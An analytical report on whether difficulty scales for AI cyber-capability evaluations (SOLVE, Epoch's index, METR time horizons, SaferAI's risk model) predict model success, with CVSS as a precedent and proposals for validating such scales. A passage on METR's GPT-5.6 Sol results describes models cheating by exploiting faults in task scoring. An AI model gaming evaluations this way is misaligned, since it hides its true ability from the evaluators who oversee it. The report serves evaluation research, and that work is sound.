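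Irregular's comparison with DownUnderCTF shows that ratings can predict results in a hacking competition, and ADeLe's prediction tests show that they can predict results on text questions. Neither tested whether ratings can predict what a novice could do in a laboratory with a model's help.

A feature that accurately predicts success could still rank tasks in the wrong order by uplift, which is the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it. Suppose 60% of people complete one task without AI and 66% complete it with AI, while the rates for another task are 6% and 30%. The first task is easier in both conditions, but its uplift is 1.1, compared with 5 for the second. Researchers therefore need to test whether the feature predicts uplift, using results from people working with and without AI.

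Large human trials can take months, so Vaccaro and colleagues also suggest predicting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores:

uplift = β₁ × (score on benchmark 1) + β₂ × (score on benchmark 2) + …

The weights β would come from earlier trials, and developers would run a new trial as a spot check or when the predicted uplift crossed a limit. This is another version of the combined approach, with benchmarks in place of expert-rated features. But every model used to fit the weights needs its own uplift result, so estimating weights for three benchmarks takes trials of at least three models, and checking the prediction takes at least one more.

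## Does the scale hold as AI systems improve?

Difficulties and weights that researchers estimate from this year's AI systems are useful to a developer only if they still apply to next year's. Critics of learned scales doubt that they will, because the estimates depend on which systems and tasks were in the data. Rivera and colleagues say in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* that future models will need their own calibration. Expert ratings don't depend on any AI system, but they describe how hard a task is for people, which may become a worse guide to how hard it is for a machine.

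### When a new model shifts the scale

In IRT, researchers have to choose where to put zero on the scale, and they often put it at the average ability of the models in the data. Suppose three models have abilities of −1, 0 and 1, and researchers add a fourth with an ability of 4. The average rises to 1, so the software subtracts 1 from every ability and difficulty.

| Scale | Weak model | Middle model | Strong model | New model | One task |
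|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average at zero, three models | −1 | 0 | 1 | – | 0 |
| Average at zero, four models | −2 | −1 | 0 | 3 | −1 |
| Weak model fixed at 130, strong model at 150 | 130 | 140 | 150 | 180 | 140 |

When the scale changes, the predictions stay the same, but a threshold written as a number isn't adjusted automatically. If a developer had promised extra safeguards for models with an ability of 2 or higher, a later model at 2.5 on the old scale would be at 1.5 on the new one and would no longer require them.

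Researchers can prevent this by fixing the positions of some tasks or models, called anchors. The scale needs one fixed value to set its zero and another to set the size of a point. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* takes both from a single benchmark, WinoGrande. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the published index now uses two models instead. Epoch fits everything on a raw scale, then shifts and stretches the result so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. The last row of the table uses the weak and strong models as anchors in the same way, and its numbers don't depend on whether the new model is in the data.

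### What anchoring cannot repair

The scores of Epoch's two anchor models have no uncertainty because they are fixed by definition. Any error in the estimated gap between the anchors affects the scores of all the other models. Suppose the raw gap is 2.0 and a newer model is 2.0 above GPT-5, which gives it a score of 170. If new benchmark results shrink the estimated gap to 1.6, the newer model's score rises to 175, even though nobody has retested it. Scores change the most for models far above the anchors, which are usually the ones safety evaluators care about.

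Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that a model's score may shift slightly even when the model's own data have not changed, and that Epoch may revisit the anchors. When a reader of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* asked how the index would work once current benchmarks are saturated, the reply offered only a "rough plan" to keep the two anchors.

Anchors also become less useful as AI systems improve. The best models get nearly everything right on an old benchmark such as WinoGrande, and an old anchor model gets almost nothing right on the newest benchmarks. Researchers then have to connect old and new through a chain of intermediate benchmarks and models. If each of four links has an independent typical error of 0.2 points, the whole chain has a typical error of 0.4 points.

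Even with anchoring, researchers must also choose which tasks to include in the data. Anthropic built its own version of Epoch's index from about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and applied it to Claude Mythos Preview. In that model's system card, Anthropic calls the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty, because another reasonable selection could have made the model look stronger or weaker. Anthropic and Epoch use the same method, but few evaluations connect Anthropic's internal data to the public data, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

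Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for Mythos Preview. Easy tasks give little information about a system's ability, so its score had wide error bars. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a model whose ability is 3 points above the benchmark's difficulty scores 95% and one 4 points above scores 98%, a difference that a few faulty questions can hide.

Anthropic was watching for AI systems that dramatically speed up AI research, so it checked whether its own progress had accelerated. It divided the recent rate of improvement by the earlier rate and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where it placed the break between the two periods. The company had to rely on other evidence, such as interviews with the people behind the gains, to conclude that AI assistance had not doubled the pace of progress.

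### How many skills are there?

Researchers who look for several abilities in the data disagree on how many there are. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) reports three factors: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. ADeLe's designers contrast those three with the single general factor from Ilić's work. The journal version of that work, Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), describes both a general factor and a narrower one that combines knowledge with reading and writing. Epoch's 2025 analysis found that two components, general capability and "Claudiness", explain most of the variation in benchmark scores.

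These counts conflict less than they seem to. The correlations between the three factors are 0.43, 0.51 and 0.22, so one general component would capture about 60% of the variation in the factors. Researchers can therefore partly choose whether to report three related skills or one broad skill. The evidence is also limited, since the 95% interval for the weakest correlation runs from −0.14 to 0.53, about the width to expect from 30 models. All three factors rose with model size, so a sample that mixes very small and very large models will tend to show a strong general factor, while a sample of similar-sized models may not.

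*A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, estimates four abilities instead of one for every model and several groups of people. Only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark had results, and repeated runs of the same analysis settled on different sets of abilities. The runs agreed only after the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that new releases in a model family tend to improve on old ones. Results can override the assumption about new releases, but when a new model has few results, part of its apparent progress comes from that assumption.

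Factor analysis can't detect a skill that every model has or that none has, because it works from differences between models. If no current model can keep a long hacking operation hidden from defenders, all of them fail every task that requires it, and the results can't show whether concealment or something else was the obstacle. Once a model acquires the skill, some of those tasks become much easier for it than others, and none of the old factors could have predicted which. This is a serious weakness in dangerous-capability evaluation, where evaluators often watch for skills that no model has yet. Raters who had scored concealment separately, as SOLVE+ requires, would already know which tasks to check.

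### Tasks that nobody solves and tasks that everybody solves

IRT software often estimates a task's difficulty as the value that makes the observed results most probable (the maximum-likelihood estimate). An unsolved task has no finite estimate of this kind. Suppose models with abilities of −1, 0 and 1 each attempt a task once and fail. The probability of all three failures is 61% if the difficulty is 2, 93% if it is 4, and 99% if it is 6, and it keeps rising as the difficulty increases. Two unsolved tasks therefore look equally hard, even if the models were close to solving one and far from solving the other.

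Researchers can get a finite number by adding an assumption, but the number depends on that assumption. Epoch AI raises any benchmark score below 0.1% to 0.1%. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a score of 0.1% means the benchmark's difficulty is 6.9 raw points above the model's capability. If Epoch had set the minimum at 1%, the gap would be 4.6 points.

Nguyen and Fithian use the time a task takes people to help estimate the difficulty of tasks that no system has solved. Their model predicts a task's difficulty from its human time, then adjusts the prediction using the results. For an unsolved task, the estimate is usable if the link between time and difficulty continues beyond the tasks that systems have solved. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that it does. Among tasks that take people more than a day, difficulty could rise much faster or more slowly with time than it does among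 shorter tasks.

Experts can rank unsolved tasks without adjusting solve data. To include the DownUnderCTF challenge that no team solved, Irregular had to assume a first-solve time and add 1 to every solve count, because zero has no logarithm. The challenge's SOLVE score needed no adjustment. Nobody can check the experts' ranking while the tasks remain unsolved, but evaluators can record it and later compare it with the order in which AI systems solve them.

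Tasks that every system solves cause the opposite problem. Their estimated difficulty has no lower limit, and they no longer show which system is stronger. Expert ratings can still rank these tasks, so evaluators can report that all the systems are at, say, level 7 or above. But evaluators still need harder tasks to tell the systems apart.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that many of the benchmarks people first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview were close to saturated, and that the two models seemed about equal. Some testers had also used an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview. With harder benchmarks included, Epoch estimated that the released version of Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend in cyber capability (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead. Epoch found no unsaturated benchmark for finding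 flaws in source code, so it could not measure progress on that skill in the same way.

A benchmark can be saturated well below 100%. Epoch treats 65% as the highest possible score on ExploitGym, a set of real software flaws, because many of the flaws probably don't allow the kind of attack that counts as a success. Faulty questions have a similar effect. *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 moved from ninth to second place among 11 models when researchers removed the 8.8% of questions with errors from GSM8K, a popular mathematics benchmark.

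Epoch requires every model in its index to have at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%. If a new model scored above 90% on all but three benchmarks, Epoch could not place it on the scale until someone tested it on a harder benchmark. Evaluators using expert ratings could at least say which levels the model had passed.

### Hard for people, easy for machines

Irregular says it is unclear, even in theory, whether a task is similarly difficult for people and models. It adds that scores for the two may one day "significantly diverge".

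The best models already outscore experts on some subjects. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, the Policy Lab reports scores of 22% for skilled generalists (below the 25% expected from guessing), 81% for experts, and 95% for the best model. On WMDP, a set of questions about hazardous knowledge, experts score 43% in chemistry and 61% in biology, while the best models score 81% and 88%. Someone who rated these questions by how few people can answer them would overestimate their difficulty for a model.

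Most people easily solve abstract visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI, but many models do not. The Policy Lab had to exclude eight such benchmarks from the version of its index that gives each test-taker a single ability. This divergence may be temporary. In six of the lab's ten final runs, the best models had already passed average people on the ability these puzzles measure, and they would pass domain experts in 2027 if the trend continues. In the other four runs, they were still below average people.

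Comparisons of individual tasks also give mixed results. The time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty for AI well across METR's 228 software tasks, but hardly at all among those that take humans 2 to 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found only a weak link between human time and AI difficulty across a wide range of economically relevant tasks. Truong and colleagues report indirect evidence from programming courses. When language models tried to imitate students solving C++ problems, the best model's answers reproduced the students' abilities with a correlation of only about 0.36. Models learn mostly from correct code, so they struggle to make a beginner's mistakes.

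Memorisation is another cause of divergence. If a task and its solution were in a model's training data, the model may solve it from memory, however hard the task is for people. Suppose a system solves half of the tasks at human level 5 and, on a curve with a steepness of 1, should solve 12% at level 7. If three of the ten level-7 tasks have leaked and the system has memorised their solutions, its expected success rate on the ten tasks rises to 38%, and its ability would appear to be 6.5 instead of 5.

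Leaked tasks distort learned scales too. Anchor tasks are especially vulnerable because evaluators reuse them for years. If an anchor task leaks, newer models solve it more often, but its difficulty on the scale stays the same, so their abilities look higher than they are. Evaluators can reduce the risk by keeping tasks private and by comparing a system's results on old and new tasks that have the same rating.

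### When the link keeps moving

A human difficulty scale can still predict AI success after the relationship between the two changes. If every task becomes two points easier for new systems, evaluators can record a two-point rise in ability. The scale loses its predictive value when some kinds of task become easier much faster than others.

Suppose every task at level 6 is hard because it requires either specialist knowledge or concealment. An older system with an ability of 4 solves 12% of both kinds. A newer one has gained four points on knowledge but only one on concealment, so it solves 88% of the knowledge tasks and 27% of the concealment tasks. If 80% of the level-6 tasks in a suite test knowledge, the newer system solves 76% of them, which suggests an ability of about 7.1. If only 20% do, it solves 39% and seems to have an ability of about 5.6. The experts' ratings are the same in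 both suites, and all of them may correctly describe how hard the tasks are for people.

A fixed human scale still helps evaluators judge how much a success matters. If a system completes a new task that would take an expert a month, it has done something most attackers could not do alone, whatever made the task easy for the system. Capability thresholds often concern this kind of help. But evaluators can't assume the system will succeed at other tasks with the same rating.

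To predict a system's success from expert ratings, evaluators need to recheck the link between the two for each generation of systems. They can keep the experts' feature scores and estimate new weights, or plot each system's success rate against each rated demand, as ADeLe does for a single system. If the success rate no longer falls steadily as the rating rises, the rating has stopped predicting success for that system.

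METR's data show that a scale can remain useful for comparing AI systems even where its units of human time are unreliable. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each system's ability with a statistical model that allows for the flat stretch. After a simple rescaling, the estimates matched the logarithms of METR's published time horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996. The published figures therefore still track growth in ability, but a developer who set a threshold in minutes would need to know whether it falls in the flat stretch.

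## What happens when an untested scale is trusted

A scale can gain authority without further testing, as each new user cites earlier ones and readers start to treat the scores as established measurements. SOLVE, Irregular's difficulty scale for hacking challenges, is a useful case because the company stated the scale's limits at the start.

### From version 0.5 to "open standard"

Irregular published SOLVE as version 0.5, described it as "not an objective score", and warned that nobody had yet tested it at large scale. The company was already using it internally and asked other researchers for comments. Its evidence was the comparison with 16 challenges from one human competition.

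Later descriptions of SOLVE are more confident. In an article about its tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Irregular called SOLVE an "open standard" that Anthropic and others had adopted. Irregular added, when it announced an $80 million funding round, that the UK government also used SOLVE and that Anthropic had used it "to vet cyber risks in Claude 4". The technology news site SiliconANGLE (2025) repeated this claim, as did Sequoia Capital, an investor in the company, in *Partnering with Irregular*. All three use nearly the same wording, so the repetitions add no independent evidence. By contrast, Irregular's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 Cybersecurity Capabilities Evaluation* describes SOLVE as "an internal scoring system".

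When it announced SOLVE+, which extends SOLVE to whole operations, Irregular wrote that leading AI laboratories had used SOLVE for the previous 18 months. That use doesn't by itself validate the scale. It must have produced many results that could test whether success falls as the score rises, but the announcement doesn't include this comparison. Irregular labels SOLVE+ version 0.5 and again calls the scale subjective.

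The scale's scope also grew. Irregular had excluded simulated network attacks and malware development from SOLVE. But it uses SOLVE score ranges to sort the challenges on its evaluation platform into five levels, and those challenges include simulated networks and tests of avoiding detection. The competition results provide no evidence about either kind of task.

### What the system cards document

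Anthropic's use of SOLVE is on record. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic sorted its hacking challenges into SOLVE's bands and tracked progress within each band. Adding up the results for its five groups of challenges gives these totals:

| SOLVE band | Challenges | Solved by Opus 4 | Solved by Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 29 | 23 (79%) | 21 (72%) |
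| Medium | 15 | 5 (33%) | 2 (13%) |
| Hard | 14 | 3 (21%) | 2 (14%) |

The ratings separate easy challenges from the rest but barely separate medium from hard, and Sonnet 4 did equally well on medium and hard challenges. With so few challenges, this could be chance. But the results give little support to the idea that a model that solves a hard challenge has passed a higher level than one that solves a medium one.

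Anthropic also counted a challenge as solved if a model succeeded at least once in 30 attempts. A model that succeeds in only 2.3% of attempts has an even chance of meeting that standard. Irregular originally aimed to identify the level a system can *consistently* solve, which these totals can't show.

Anthropic also gave each band a working time, which SOLVE does not do: under an hour and a half for easy challenges, up to four hours for medium ones and much longer for hard ones. Anthropic based these times on expert advice and some human results, and called them very rough. A reader who takes "hard" to mean well over four hours of work, without that caveat, will trust the label more than Anthropic did.

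The SOLVE scale had the least support on the tasks that mattered most to the assessment. The company treated network challenges as key indicators of catastrophic risk because they come closest to real operations. It graded one of its four network challenges as easy and three as medium, although Irregular had left such challenges out of SOLVE's scope. The system card gives no SOLVE band for its three largest simulations, each with 25 to 50 machines.

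The system card supports the claim that Anthropic used SOLVE in vetting Claude 4, but it doesn't show that different ratings would have changed the outcome. Anthropic concluded from its evaluations that the models did not show catastrophically risky cyber capabilities. It gave no rule for how many hard challenges a model must solve before it needs particular safeguards, and its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework, set no formal threshold for cyber capabilities at the time. The system card therefore documents SOLVE as a way to label tasks and follow progress. Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025), a short summary of further tests by Irregular (then called Pattern Labs), discusses the models' strengths and weaknesses without mentioning SOLVE.

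Irregular's recent reports also rely on difficulty bands to different degrees. In its 18-month comparison of AI models, Irregular describes the change in the hard tier as the most notable. Because the tasks in each tier stayed fixed, higher success rates are evidence of improvement whatever the tier is called, but the claim that models can now do *hard* work depends on the ratings. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* groups results into four bands of predicted difficulty, but its main conclusion doesn't depend on them. Irregular judged that GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached a new threshold, because GPT-5.5 had already found the most severe flaws.

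### Reading difficulty as uplift

With SOLVE+, Irregular argues that because a score estimates how hard a task is for a person, it can also indicate a model's uplift, the gap between what an operator could do alone and what they could do with the model. If a model completes a step rated at expert level, it supplies expert-level ability to its operator.

This is a reasonable first guess for a model that reliably does the whole step by itself on request. It is weaker for a model that succeeds once in 30 attempts, since a newcomer may not recognise which attempt worked. It also assumes that a user can get the same performance from the model as professional evaluators.

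The gap in difficulty also misses uplift from speed and scale. Suppose a criminal can already do steps up to level 6, and a model can do them only up to level 3. The model offers no uplift by Irregular's definition. But if it does those steps a thousand times a day for a few dollars, the criminal can attack far more targets. In its 2025 system card, Anthropic included this kind of scaling, by both unskilled and elite groups, among its main concerns.

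### How one misranked task changes a risk estimate

SaferAI converts difficulty into expected financial damage. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) model nine kinds of attack, from simple phishing to espionage by a leading state. For each kind, they estimate the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, the chance of success and the resulting damage. They also ask how each figure would change if the attackers had an AI system of a given ability.

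The researchers measure the system's ability by the hardest task it can do on Cybench or BountyBench, rather than using SOLVE. BountyBench contains real flaws from programs that pay people for reporting them. It has no reliable measure of difficulty, and the size of the reward was a poor guide. The researchers therefore had a language model rank 47 tasks in four ways: by scoring each task, by estimating how long a person would need, by repeatedly removing the easiest remaining task, and by repeatedly removing the hardest. They combined the four lists and had one security expert rank some of the tasks as a check.

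The ranking matters because Murray and colleagues, in their methodology paper, assume that a system able to do one task can do every task ranked below it. They ask experts to imagine a system that solves the chosen task and all easier ones more than nine times in ten. Real systems follow the ranking less closely. The best one in the data, OpenAI's Codex agent with the o3 model, solved the tasks ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41.

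To turn this into a single level, the researchers add up the ranks, which gives 113, and find the longest run of tasks, starting from the easiest, whose ranks total no more than 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding task 15 would make it 120, so they credit the system with the 14 easiest tasks. Task 14, a flaw in a program called Paddle, is one of ten tasks for which they have estimates, so it becomes the input to the risk model. The system had solved only two of those 14 tasks, and Paddle was not one of them.

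Suppose the task ranked 41 is easier than the language model estimated and belongs at 31. The tasks from 31 to 40 each move up one place, so the solved task at 35 moves to 36.

| Ranking | Ranks of the solved tasks | Sum | Tasks credited | Input to the risk model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 3, 5, 29, 35, 41 | 113 | 14 | Paddle (rank 14) |
| One task moved from 41 to 31 | 3, 5, 29, 31, 36 | 104 | 13 | AgentScope (rank 3) |

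The sum is now one short of 105, so the system loses credit for Paddle. Because none of the ten chosen tasks lies between ranks 3 and 14, the input falls to the third-easiest task. Every part of the risk model tied to BountyBench then uses experts' estimates for a much weaker system. Yet the old and new rankings are almost identical, with a Spearman correlation of 0.99. Murray and colleagues report that their automated rankings correlate highly with experts' rankings, but this kind of error can occur even when the correlation is high.

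The published version seems to have a similar problem. The human experts gave estimates for only five BountyBench tasks, and the researchers chose LibreChat as the input for that version, stating that it ranks 13th. However, it is 16th in their table of chosen tasks. If the table is right, LibreChat's rank exceeds the 14-task limit, and the procedure should have selected AgentScope for the published version too.

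A lower input doesn't always produce a lower risk estimate. For most of the nine attacks, SaferAI used language models to simulate the experts, and the simulated experts sometimes estimated *less* uplift from a harder task than from an easier one. Murray and colleagues suggest that the simulated experts may have responded to how relevant a task was, or that their judgment of its difficulty may even have been more accurate than the ranking.

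The researchers acknowledge most of these weaknesses, including that systems solve tasks out of order. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and present the model as a starting point for criticism. But someone may later quote the damage estimate without this advice, and a reader who sees only the dollar figure can't tell that it depends on where a language model placed one task in a list.

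### The precedent of CVSS

Security professionals have been through this before with CVSS, the severity score from which Irregular took its bands. CVSS dates from 2005, and FIRST, an international association of security response teams, maintains it. In version 3.1, a rater answers eight questions about a software flaw. If the flaw affects only the program that contains it, the severity score is

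6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)] + 8.22 × V × X × P × U

rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10. C, I and A represent the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. The other four letters represent how an attacker reaches the flaw, how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs and whether a user must do something first. Experts decided what number each answer should stand for.

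A flaw scores 9.8, or "critical", if anyone on the internet can easily exploit it, without logging in, to take full control of a program. If a second rater thinks a victim must first click a link, U falls from 0.85 to 0.62 and the score drops to 8.8, or "high".

In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2024), Wunder and colleagues surveyed 196 CVSS users and found that they rated even very common types of flaw inconsistently. When 59 of them rated the same flaws again later, 68% gave different severity ratings than before. Most participants knew about the system's problems but still considered it useful.

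*Towards Improving CVSS* (Spring and colleagues, 2018) argues that the designers of the CVSS formula did not justify it, and that organisations treat the score as a measure of risk when it describes only technical severity. The same flaw can also score differently between versions. Heartbleed got 5.0 under version 2 and 7.5 under version 3. For version 4.0, released in 2023, FIRST replaced the formula with a table based on experts' comparisons of different kinds of flaw.

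By then, other organisations had built CVSS into their rules. Companies that handle card payments must have outside specialists scan their systems, and a flaw that scores 4.0 or more generally means a failed scan. A tenth of a point, which may come from one rater's doubtful answer, can therefore decide whether a company complies. Once a cut-off is in a contract or regulation, the scale is harder to correct because corrections can change who passes.

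The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is the data-driven response to CVSS. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues introduced it in 2019 to predict which flaws attackers would use, and it now estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. It learns its weights from records of real attacks. FIRST compared EPSS with CVSS on attacks observed in October 2023. A company that fixed every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more would have fixed 57% of all flaws and covered 82% of the exploited ones. If it had instead fixed every flaw with an EPSS probability of at least 10%, it would have fixed less than 3% of all flaws and covered 63% of the exploited ones.

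EPSS doesn't entirely replace CVSS, because it doesn't estimate how much damage an attack would do. It also needs a steady record of attacks, and its designers must keep retraining it as attackers change their habits. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities have no comparable record for the most serious harms, so they can't count on a later data-driven scale to correct the errors of a first one. They therefore have more reason to test their first scale before others build rules on it.

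### Data-driven scales need corrections too

Estimating task difficulty from results doesn't stop people from trusting a scale too early. In March 2026, METR corrected its time-horizon analysis, which lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A 20% correction could move a model from ten hours to eight, below a safeguard threshold of nine hours.

METR later published three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated. Suppose a model attempts a task 20 times, succeeding honestly 8 times, exploiting a fault in the scoring 6 times and failing 6 times. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if evaluators exclude those runs and 70% if cheating counts as success. With a 50% cut-off, the task counts as within the model's ability under the second and third rules but not the first. More runs under the same conditions won't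 settle which rule is right, because they won't show whether a model that cheated could have done the task honestly.

Faulty tasks also distort the estimates. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that models often failed, out of the 500 in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. It reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4% of the audited tasks, about 82, had tests that reject correct solutions. Under item response theory, such tasks would be rated very difficult. Researchers who then look for the features that make tasks hard, as Ge and colleagues did on this benchmark, are partly explaining errors in the tests. People had already checked the tasks for the benchmark's designers, and many researchers had relied on the results before the audit.

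These corrections were possible because METR had recorded individual runs and OpenAI could compare solutions with tests. Evaluators can't correct an expert's rating in the same way unless the expert recorded the reasons for it.

### Why use a scale before testing it?

Once a model is ready, developers have to decide whether to release it, and the evidence will be incomplete. If they refuse to use any untested scale, they still have to judge how significant a success is, but they will do so privately. An explicit rubric at least lets other people find mistakes. The problem with LibreChat's rank is visible only because SaferAI published its ranking and procedure. Murray and colleagues likewise argue that publishing numbers lets experts point to the exact estimate they disagree with, which they can't do when they are told only that risk has risen "significantly".

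This defence works only where the ratings are published. Irregular provides a calculator with its ratings for the 16 competition challenges, so anyone can dispute them. For the private challenges that laboratories mostly use, outsiders can criticise the rubric but not the ratings.

How much trust an untested scale deserves also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Using it to choose which transcripts to read, or to order further tests after a surprising success, is fairly safe. Using it to rule out danger is riskier. Anthropic described its challenges that involve attacking software on remote servers as effective "rule-out" tests, because a model that can't do them is unlikely to help much with a real attack. But if a challenge rated easy is hard for some reason the raters missed, a model's failure on it is little evidence that the model isn't dangerous.

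### What a validation should contain

Two people should each rate every task and divide long operations into steps without seeing the other's work, the authors' difficulty labels or any results. Most of the tasks should lie near the boundaries that affect decisions, such as 7.0 on SOLVE. The raters should report how often they put the same task in different bands.

Before anyone runs a system, the raters should write down what they expect and what result would count against the scale, then leave a dated copy with an outside party. For example, they might predict that a system which solves half of the medium tasks will solve about 12% of the hard ones. Irregular already scores its scenarios before testing, so this would add little work. The raters should also record how many attempts the system will get and how cheating will be treated, because changing either afterward can change the result.

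Evaluators should test the scale on held-out tasks, and preferably whole kinds of task, that played no part in building it. A scale meant for network operations has to be tested on network operations tasks. The smaller the predicted difference in success rates, the more tasks evaluators need. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 12% at the usual 5% significance level, they need about 22 tasks in each difficulty band. To detect a fall from 33% to 21%, as in Opus 4's results between medium and hard tasks, they would need about 220 in each band. If the scale is supposed to describe human skill or uplift, people of different skill levels have to attempt the tasks as well.

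Evaluators should test whether rater disagreement would change their decisions by repeating the analysis with the second rater's scores, and again with each score shifted by as much as raters typically disagree. SaferAI could reorder its BountyBench tasks a thousand times within plausible limits and report how often the input changes from Paddle to another task. If the decision is the same every time, the remaining disagreement does little harm. If it changes in a third of the cases, the developer should collect better evidence or apply the safeguards anyway.

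The scale should have a published version history. Each score should be listed with the version that produced it, and each new version should come with old and new scores for the same set of tasks. When a correction moves a past result across a threshold, the developer should say so and reconsider the decision that relied on that result. Private tasks can stay private if an outside reviewer holds the full record and the public history lists the changes in each band. The history should also include failed predictions, since a user can't tell from a list of improvements how often the earlier scores were wrong.
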